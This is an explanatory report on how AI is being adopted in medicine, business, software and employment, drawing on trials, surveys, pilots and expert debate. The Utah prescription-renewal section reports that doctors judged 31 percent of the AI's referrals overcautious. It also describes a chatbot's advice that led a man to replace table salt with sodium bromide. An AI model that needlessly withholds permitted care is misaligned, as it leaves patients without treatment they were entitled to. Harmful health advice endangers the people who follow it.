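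Waiting for trial results also harms patients. Many people diagnosed with pulmonary fibrosis when rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began will die before its results come out. One compromise is accelerated approval, in which the FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate endpoint and the company is supposed to prove the benefit later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 that of 46 cancer treatments approved this way more than five years earlier, only 20 had since been shown to help patients live longer or better.

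The safest way to shorten a trial is to cut time that produces no evidence. Researchers learn about rentosertib's effects while a patient takes it for a year, but not while a hospital waits for a contract or looks for its next volunteer. Teslo expects AI to help reduce these delays by matching patients to trials, choosing sites and drafting applications, but doubts that it will shorten trials much unless regulators also change their rules.

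## Why does AI in health care still depend on clinicians?

An AI system that diagnoses as accurately as a doctor still can't treat most patients. In most countries, only licensed professionals may prescribe restricted medicines or operate, insurers mostly pay for work done by those professionals, and many treatments must be given in person. AI has therefore been slow to take over clinicians' decisions, though it has spread quickly as a way to do their paperwork.

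### From diagnosis to treatment

A more accurate AI model would improve diagnosis but leave the other steps in a patient's care unchanged. Suppose an American woman tells an AI system about her stiff, swollen fingers, and it correctly suspects rheumatoid arthritis. Someone still has to feel her joints and draw her blood, and the results may be in hospital records that the AI can't open. A licensed clinician has to prescribe a drug, her insurer has to cover it, and a nurse may have to show her how to inject it. If the drug harms her, she needs to know whom she can hold responsible.

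The FDA must also normally authorise diagnostic software as a medical device before a company can sell it. The agency has authorised well over a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for medical images, but no chatbots, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

| Task | Can AI do it? | Who may do it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
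| Write up an appointment | Yes | Anyone, but the clinician signs the note |
| Read a scan | For many conditions | A doctor, unless the FDA has authorised the AI to report alone |
| Diagnose from symptoms and tests | Often, if it has the right information | A licensed clinician, with the same exception |
| Prescribe | For some drugs | A licensed clinician, except in a few state pilots |
| Examine, inject or operate | Rarely | A licensed clinician, or trained staff under one |

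All of these tasks take up the time of people who are in short supply. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) cites a projection that the United States could lack up to 86,000 doctors by 2036. AI can directly relieve a shortage of people who read scans or renew prescriptions, but it can help with a shortage of surgeons only by taking over their other work.

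A medical AI can have legal permission and still spread slowly. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina and reports a result without a doctor. In a trial with 900 patients at primary care clinics, it detected 87 percent of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021. Yet *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims under that code by mid-2023, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find an eye doctor for the patients with damage.

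### Notes first, diagnosis later

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered almost 1,700 American doctors in January and February. Of those asked about their use of AI at work, 72 percent used it for at least one purpose, up from 48 percent in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81 percent also includes doctors who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 figures below come from the association's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*.

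| Doctors who use AI for | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Notes are an easy place to start using AI because a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the note saves the doctor's own time, and the doctor was there and can correct the draft before signing it. The savings can be modest, though. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 trial with 238 doctors, Lukac and colleagues found that one program cut the time spent on each note by about 10 percent compared with doctors who didn't have it, while another made no clear difference.

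Checking a diagnosis takes more effort, because the doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning, and a mistake can do far more harm. Doctors also worry about who would be liable. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI, 31 percent put clear liability rules first, and that option had the best average rank. Most also said it mattered whether a tool was covered by their malpractice insurance and whether it worked smoothly with their patient records.

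The 17 percent figure for diagnosis probably understates AI's influence on medical decisions. A doctor who asks AI for the latest research on a patient's unusual symptoms is getting help with a decision, even if the survey counts the request as a research summary. The use of AI for research summaries has tripled since 2024, growing much faster than its use for writing notes.

### A Swedish trial of breast screening

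Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the standard double reading or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring images.

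Interim results from August 2023 showed that radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent fewer readings. The final results took until January 2026 because a cancer that radiologists miss may not cause symptoms for a year or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

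These percentages are the trial's measure of sensitivity:

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed before the next screening)

Radiologists with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed at or between screenings, and those without it found 262 of 355. That is 76 more cancers found with AI, but only 11 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (82 rather than 93), a 12 percent drop that could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening worse, but it didn't test whether AI saves lives.

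A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The AI replaced many second readings but no first ones, so it saves work only where two radiologists would otherwise read each mammogram. In American clinics, usually only one does, so AI would have to clear some women without a radiologist's review to save as much work there.

Screening programmes have adopted AI at very different speeds. The programme in Denmark's capital region started using it in November 2021, while the Swedish trial was still enrolling. In 2023, Capio S:t Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each scan. The British government chose to run another trial first, and announced in February 2025 that it would involve almost 700,000 women. Another trial is a reasonable precaution, because the Swedish trial tested one AI product in one region, and results may differ with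 other software, cameras and radiologists. But it adds years to a process that had already taken almost five years.

### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act alone. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test new products. For the start-up Doctronic, it made exceptions to laws on professional licensing and telehealth prescribing, among others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

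Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay Doctronic $4 to renew a prescription for any of about 190 common drugs. The company's AI checks the patient's identity, finds the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health. It then either sends a renewal for up to 90 days to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new treatment, changing an existing one or renewing addictive drugs. Doctors have to approve the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before anything reaches a pharmacy, and they review the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the AI calls a doctor only when its rules require it.

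Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The company also reports 97 percent agreement, but this counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The doctors relied only on information the AI had gathered, so neither figure measures whether the AI failed to ask about something important. The AI withheld renewal in the remaining 28 percent of cases, and doctors judged 31 percent of the referrals they reviewed to be overcautious.

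By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests, and its AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which used data that Utah journalists obtained. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Doctronic reports no adverse events. But even if 600 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 200, for the same statistical reason that it takes so many miles to show that driverless cars are safe.

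Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news, and 11 of them asked the state to stop it. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told Perrone that the list of drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has since removed several drugs from the list. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the pilot started.

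Missing records may be a bigger problem than faulty reasoning. Patients who take levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, need blood tests to use it safely. Jaiswal and colleagues, in an August 2026 article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, note that public documents don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it doesn't, it has to rely on patients to remember and report that information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to health records, and compares the pilot with ordinary practice, where the person renewing a prescription may not have the full record either. *Healthcare AI*, a later set of state slides for the medical board, lists better record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

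It is also unclear who would pay for an AI's mistake. A patient whose doctor renews the wrong drug can complain to the licensing board or sue the doctor, who carries insurance. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service cap damages and send disputes to arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided how much responsibility the company bears, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

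In autumn 2026 Utah also let an AI system write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI uses photographs and a questionnaire to choose creams and other topical treatments for mild and moderate acne from a preapproved list. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then reviews a weekly sample. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the law professor Sara Gerke says that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, so the system may still need FDA authorisation as a device.

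### Asking a chatbot instead

Anyone with a phone can get health advice from a chatbot without involving a clinician. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. AI companies generally present such answers as information, not as diagnosis or treatment, and have offered them without a medical licence or FDA authorisation. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30 percent of doctors thought most of their patients used AI for health questions, but only 8 percent said most of their patients told them about it.

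Chatbots can explain things well. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a public forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's in almost four out of five evaluations. But they judged only the written answers, and the researchers didn't check whether the people who asked got better.

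*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested how well people use medical advice from AI models. In the study, 1,298 British adults read descriptions of a medical problem and said what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the models were given the same descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, and did no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important details or didn't recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

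Newer models may be better at prompting users for missing details, and a healthy volunteer reading from a script has less reason to be thorough than someone in pain. But the study shows that a model's exam results are a poor guide to how well patients will do with it, because part of a doctor's work is finding out what the patient hasn't thought to mention.

Bad advice can also do serious harm. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man who was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations after consulting ChatGPT and replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Such case reports can't show how common harm is, and they leave out patients whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time.

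### Protecting patients or protecting doctors?

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills to license medical AI, told Perrone that resistance comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their livelihoods. Doctors have resisted competition before. American medical associations have long opposed letting nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, work without a doctor's supervision. Yet in a trial published in 2000, Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to a nurse practitioner or a doctor for primary care and found that the two groups were about equally healthy six months later.

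That result doesn't hold for all medical work. Chan and Chen's *The Productivity of Professions* (2022) found that in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, treatment by nurse practitioners led to about 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions than treatment by doctors. So the restrictions doctors defend may protect patients in emergency departments, even if they mostly protect doctors in routine check-ups.

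Self-interest seems an unlikely reason for doctors to guard prescription renewals, since the state of Utah describes them as administrative work that slows clinics down. Clinics do earn money by requiring an appointment first, but that appointment may also be the only time anyone checks the patient's blood pressure. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concern that patients who skip these visits will lose preventive care.

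Other patients already go without such visits. Up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate mental health care, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which has also approved a pilot for AI renewals of psychiatric prescriptions. For someone who would otherwise run out of antidepressants, an AI that is slightly worse than a psychiatrist could be much better than nothing. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans a year die preventable deaths because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in getting prescriptions. Even if both figures are right, AI renewals wouldn't remove some of those difficulties, such as the price of the drug.

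The case for keeping a doctor in charge is therefore strongest where a drug needs blood tests or an examination, and weakest for cheap, low-risk treatments that patients already know well. Utah's results so far compare the AI's decisions with doctors', but don't show whether patients who use the AI are healthier than those who don't. To test whether keeping a doctor in charge protects patients, researchers could offer automatic renewal to a random half of the people who request it, then count how many in each half keep taking their medicine, miss a blood test or end up in hospital.

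## Can AI remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

AI can already do some of the work that slows its own adoption. It can write the code that connects it to a company's records, draft training for the staff, and rewrite old software that newer systems can't work with. If it could also learn a job the way a new employee does, firms might hardly need to reorganise, and the decades that factories took to profit from electric motors would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. People who expect rapid change think AI will learn jobs this way. Many who expect slow change reply that managers, regulators and customers would still delay the adoption of even such an AI.

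### An employee instead of a tool

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes an AI system that could serve as a "drop-in remote worker". Firms have to build software and procedures around a chatbot, but a drop-in worker would read the same messages, join the same calls and use the same programs as its human colleagues. He thinks it could arrive while many firms are still working out how to use weaker models, so the economic gains could come in a sudden jump. If so, slow adoption of today's AI is weak evidence about how quickly firms will adopt its successors.

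Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. An AI worker with human-like abilities could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is risky because employers can't easily tell who will be good, but a firm that was happy with one AI worker could start another copy. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that a human-level AI could join the economy immediately by doing the same things skilled immigrants do.

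The comparison with immigrants suits some jobs better than others. An experienced programmer who moves to another country may start work within weeks, while an experienced surgeon may need years to requalify despite being as skilled as before.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expects AI to advance quickly but thinks its adoption could lag. He estimates that once AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, there is a 25 percent chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years, and a 50 percent chance that it will within ten. Firms that adopted computers had to hire IT staff and buy specialist software. A capable enough AI could do that work itself, so a firm could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. Regulation is Alexander's main reason for expecting a longer delay, though he thinks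 AI will win regulators over by doing well in jobs that need no approval.

Suppose an insurer needs six months to approve an AI system, a year to connect it to its records and six months to train its staff. If AI makes the connection work ten times as fast and halves the training time, the total falls from 24 months to about 10. Even if both steps became instant, approval would still take six months. Getting below that would require AI to shorten the approval too, perhaps by producing the evidence that the insurer's lawyers want.

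Once a firm has AI, it can get new versions with little effort. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted 518 releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 293 days, compared with 40 releases in about a year for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. A firm that already used Codex could get them all without a new round of purchasing. But this speeds up only deployment, because somebody still has to notice that the new version can do something the old one couldn't, and give it that work.

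### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

Patel thinks AI has seen limited use outside coding because today's models are far from being drop-in workers. He calls it "cope" to blame the time technologies take to diffuse, because he thinks this excuses the models' lack of ability. Employers pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that they would spend trillions on AI if it could do the same work. AI companies earn a tiny fraction of that.

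Patel thinks the most important ability AI still lacks is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task will be something else. It isn't worth building a separate training process for each task, whereas a person can learn them all from a few corrections.

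Epoch AI describes a result that fits Patel's account. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to write. GPT-5.2 matched the experts shortly after the benchmark's release, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that the benchmark doesn't capture everything that real jobs involve, but slow diffusion would also explain these facts.

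Patel's argument can also become circular. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. He says he will then conclude that AI still lacks some ability. But if low revenue always proves that an ability is missing, the argument rules out the possibility that AI is capable but little used. Researchers could test for this by paying for all the integration, training and legal advice at a random sample of firms. Patel would be right if AI still couldn't do the job at those firms, but if it could, obstacles outside the model would have been holding it back.

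Amodei takes a middle position. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he told Patel that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but it still had to work hard to sell to each large customer. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, he said that AI could be worth billions of dollars to a single large company even if models stopped improving, but that an organisation of 10,000 or 100,000 people takes time to change. Patel had already rejected this explanation in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He wrote that large companies are slow to transform their work because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are stodgy.

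Survey data give each of them some support. In many occupations, some workers use generative AI and others don't. The others could use the same models for much the same work, so limits on what AI can do are unlikely to be the main reason they don't. But those limits could well explain why even the workers who use AI use it for only about six hours a week.

### Obstacles that better models may not remove

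Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect the transformation to take decades, argue that many limits on AI's power are outside AI systems, and should be. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. A better programmer, human or artificial, could write new software for it, but couldn't make all the organisations involved agree to switch. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. OpenAI would not need to send them if AI could already do all of this by itself.

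The trading firm Citadel Securities made a related argument in February 2026, in reply to a viral scenario by Citrini Research and Alap Shah. In the scenario, AI has pushed American unemployment to 10.2 percent by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent, as Fortune (2026) reports. Citadel Securities replied that even if AI helps to build better AI, firms won't necessarily adopt it at an ever-increasing pace. It argued that adoption follows an S-curve because integration is expensive, governments introduce new rules, and the last adopters gain less than the first.

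An S-curve can take three years or fifty, so this argument does little to settle how soon the disruption might come. Citadel Securities also made a more testable argument. If AI were about to displace large numbers of workers, it said, daily use of AI at work should be starting to rise sharply, but the survey data looked "unexpectedly stable". Such data can reasonably test whether office workers are about to use AI all day, but a survey of workers could miss firms that had replaced their office staff with AI agents.

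The economics blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) accepts that existing organisations change slowly, but suggests that new firms could take their customers. Suppose 100 accounting firms of equal size share a market, and five of them rebuild themselves around AI. If those five double their sales every year by taking customers from the others, they will have 80 percent of the market after four years. A survey might still find that only 5 percent of firms had rebuilt themselves, if none of the others had closed. The post notes that figures weighted by market share could look different.

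The AI Futures Project gives the same answer to Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence from courts and hospitals. It argues that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. Second Thoughts compares such firms to Uber, which ignored taxi laws and grew anyway.

Customers can abandon an established service very quickly if they don't need anyone's permission. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that programmers posted up to 207,000 new questions a month on the help site Stack Overflow in 2014, but only 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause. Newcomers have a much harder time displacing established services where they need a licence, a hospital building or a long record of reliability. A start-up can't simply open a rival air traffic control system. Investors are also buying ordinary businesses,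 such as dental practices and accounting firms, to rebuild them around AI. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is too early to tell whether this will succeed.

### Software as a test case

Software should be the easiest field for AI to transform. A computer can check much of the work, few regulations restrict it, and programmers are keen early adopters. Amodei adds that programmers are socially and technically close to AI developers.

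Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing, cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude and knows it better than anyone, so few other companies are likely to match these figures yet.

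More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who began using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

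| What developers produce | Output with AI, compared with without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight at some stage, doubling AI's output raises that stage's output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 percent.

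The extra software also attracted few extra users. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover programs that companies write for their own use, where AI may have made a bigger difference.

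In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Kapoor and Narayanan use this study to support what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write it, then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has shortened the writing step, but they argue that better models won't remove the deciding or delivering. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it too, so people move on to harder decisions that can still give their firm an advantage.

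Stated this way, the argument is hard to refute, because any decision that AI takes over can count as a sign that people have moved on to harder ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also make a more testable claim, that even instant and perfect execution would change little from now on. So far, each generation of tools has helped at least somewhat. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 percent, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30 percent. Demirer told MIT Sloan that people still have to step in for some purely technical tasks because AI isn't good at them. Better models could remove those bottlenecks without any change in organisations or laws.

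AI is also taking over some of the checking. Willison (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, says the company uses automated tests, code reviews and security reviews to hold Claude's code to a higher standard than human code. Cherny warns that code written without such checks can be a mess that is hard to maintain. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of open-source developers in which only 44 percent of agents' code ended up in the developers' saved work. Changes that developers left almost entirely to AI introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-only work. The developers had volunteered to share their data, so they may not be typical.

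### Rewriting old programs

Old software is a common obstacle to new technology, and AI has become good at replacing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

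These projects show that AI can help firms finish in a few months a job that many would have put off for years. But the projects were unusually well suited to AI, because the old program already settled most questions about what the new one should do, and engineers could run both and compare the results. A company that wants a new product has no old program to work from or test against.

Cheaper programming may also let firms build their own tools instead of adapting to a supplier's. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Malo and colleagues, who report this figure, also found that purchased software had risen as a share of American investment. Buying may remain cheaper because a firm that pays almost nothing to write a program still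 has to test it, move its data, maintain it and pay for failures.

### Work without automatic checks

A programmer can run thousands of tests in minutes, but a lawyer may not learn that a contract has a flaw until a dispute arises years later. Computers can check parts of professional work, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a company's books match its bank statements. They can't easily check whether a clause will protect the client or whether an accountant has overvalued unsold coats, because the books would balance either way.

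Even software tests can miss errors that an expert would notice. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific code. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist found that one calculation was physically invalid. In fields with fewer tests, experts would have to find more of the mistakes themselves, and their time would limit how much AI could do.

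So AI adoption will probably be slower in law, accounting or management than in software. It is harder to infer the gains in other fields from the 30 percent rise in software releases, because some work doesn't have many steps after the first draft. For example, a private letter needs no more work once AI has translated it well enough to understand. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

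### What would settle the argument?

Kapoor and Narayanan say that a new AI breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view, and Aschenbrenner's argument is consistent with slow adoption until a sudden jump. News about models or about today's modest use is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute, though some other observations could.

| What to measure | If AI is removing the obstacles | If the obstacles remain |
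|---|---|---|
| Depth of use in law and accounting | AI completes whole cases or sets of accounts, and people review only a few decisions | Nearly everyone uses AI, but only for a few steps |
| Market share of firms built around AI | Multiplies within a few years | Stays small |
| Time from a model's release to its use for new kinds of work | Shortens with each model | Stays about the same |
| Staff an AI company sends to each new customer | Falls towards zero | Stays the same or rises |

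In law, the number of AI users is no longer very informative. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A better measure would be the share of routine contracts that reach clients with only a brief human review, along with how many of those later cause disputes, because careless firms would otherwise look like successful adopters.

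Firms built around AI should also have to show that they can keep their customers without selling at a loss. A start-up that spends investors' money to undercut an established accounting firm may gain market share quickly even if AI has saved it no work. Its market share will be better evidence that AI gives it an advantage once it makes a profit and keeps clients who have been through a tax audit.

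All four measures could also stay flat because models still lack the necessary abilities, as Patel believes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that forecasters revise slow scenarios if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The Bun rewrite doesn't meet the first condition, since it took less than two weeks and had a supervisor. On the second, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. If AI meets both conditions and accountants still use it for the same few steps several years later, Patel's explanation will be hard to defend.

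The earliest evidence may come from adoption times, because companies release new models every few months. Researchers would need to separate upgrades from new uses. A firm can switch an existing tool to a newer model in minutes, without reassigning any work. Giving AI a task it has never done at that firm, such as settling insurance claims, may require approval, training and a new way to handle mistakes. If firms took 18 months to add such a task with one model, 12 with the next and 6 with the one after, AI would probably be helping to remove the obstacles. Researchers would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty and risk, because firms may hand over the easiest ones first, which would hide some of the speedup.

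## Who can refuse AI, and who is affected anyway?

Most people can refuse to use AI for at least some purposes, but hardly anyone can avoid the effects of other people's use. For example, an AI system can reject a job application from someone who has never used AI.

How freely people can refuse depends partly on who makes the decision. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, distinguished optional, collective and authority decisions. In an optional decision, each person chooses for themselves, as most people do with ChatGPT at home. In a collective decision, a group reaches a consensus that its members must follow. In an authority decision, a few people with power choose for everyone else, as when the head of an insurance company tells 10,000 employees to start using an AI system.

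A technology usually spreads fastest when people in authority decide for everyone, because they don't have to persuade anyone else. This also leaves individuals the least choice, though they can still resist afterwards. In 1974 a US law required new cars not to start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this so much that Congress soon reversed the law.

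### Employer mandates and monitoring

Some American employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Employees can meet these quotas by asking for summaries of documents that nobody needs to read, so the rules may increase AI use without getting more work done. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI in performance reviews but gives them no credit for saving time. An employee there who refuses to use AI presumably risks a lower grade.

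Pressure from employers is often milder than this. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees from February 2026. In organisations that provide AI tools, 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports AI use were using it at least a few times a week, compared with 44 percent of the others, though keen users may notice their manager's support more. Many people still refuse on principle at work. Among employees in these organisations who didn't use AI at all, 43 percent said they were ethically opposed to it.

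Software may still judge the work of employees who refuse to use AI. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" for poor performance, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Amazon said supervisors could override the system. TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reports that a third of managers in offices use AI for feedback on employees.

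An employer's use of AI may matter more for workers' jobs than their own use does. Bonney and colleagues found that American firms that had deployed AI in their business functions were more likely to have shrinking workforces. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with shrinking workforces after the researchers accounted for the firm's deployment and investment. Only 2 percent of firms using AI reported that it had reduced employment, and the associations don't prove that AI caused the declines.

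American employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of all cuts and up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to figures in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). These figures depend on the reasons employers choose to give, and an executive may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are falling.

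### Applicants and benefit claimants

Employees may be able to negotiate with a manager about AI, but job applicants usually can't. As Giella describes, employers use AI agents to score applications and reject some before a person reads them.

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the system without success. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. An applicant can avoid one prejudiced recruiter by applying elsewhere, but a flaw in widely used software could affect their applications to hundreds of employers.

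Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell applicants how to request another selection process. Employers don't have to grant the request, so an applicant who objects may have to choose between accepting the software and giving up on the job.

People who claim benefits have even less choice, because they can't apply to a different government. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Its software spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost the job would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed and entitled to benefits. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, so more advanced software might not have prevented the harm. The people affected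 needed a way to correct the government's assumptions, but the government often left them to find payslips several years old.

### Default settings and AI-made content

Companies can also add AI to products that people already use. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to American home subscriptions for Word, Excel and its other office programs, and raised the monthly price from $7 to $10. Subscribers could refuse Copilot and keep the old price by switching to a plan without it, but only if they knew such a plan existed. Australia's competition regulator later sued Microsoft, alleging that it had not told roughly 2.7 million Australian customers that they had this option. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

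Default settings can also affect people who don't use the product. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that these adults clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15 percent of those that didn't. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer, which accounts for part of the gap. But the owner of a recipe website may well lose readers to these summaries without ever using AI.

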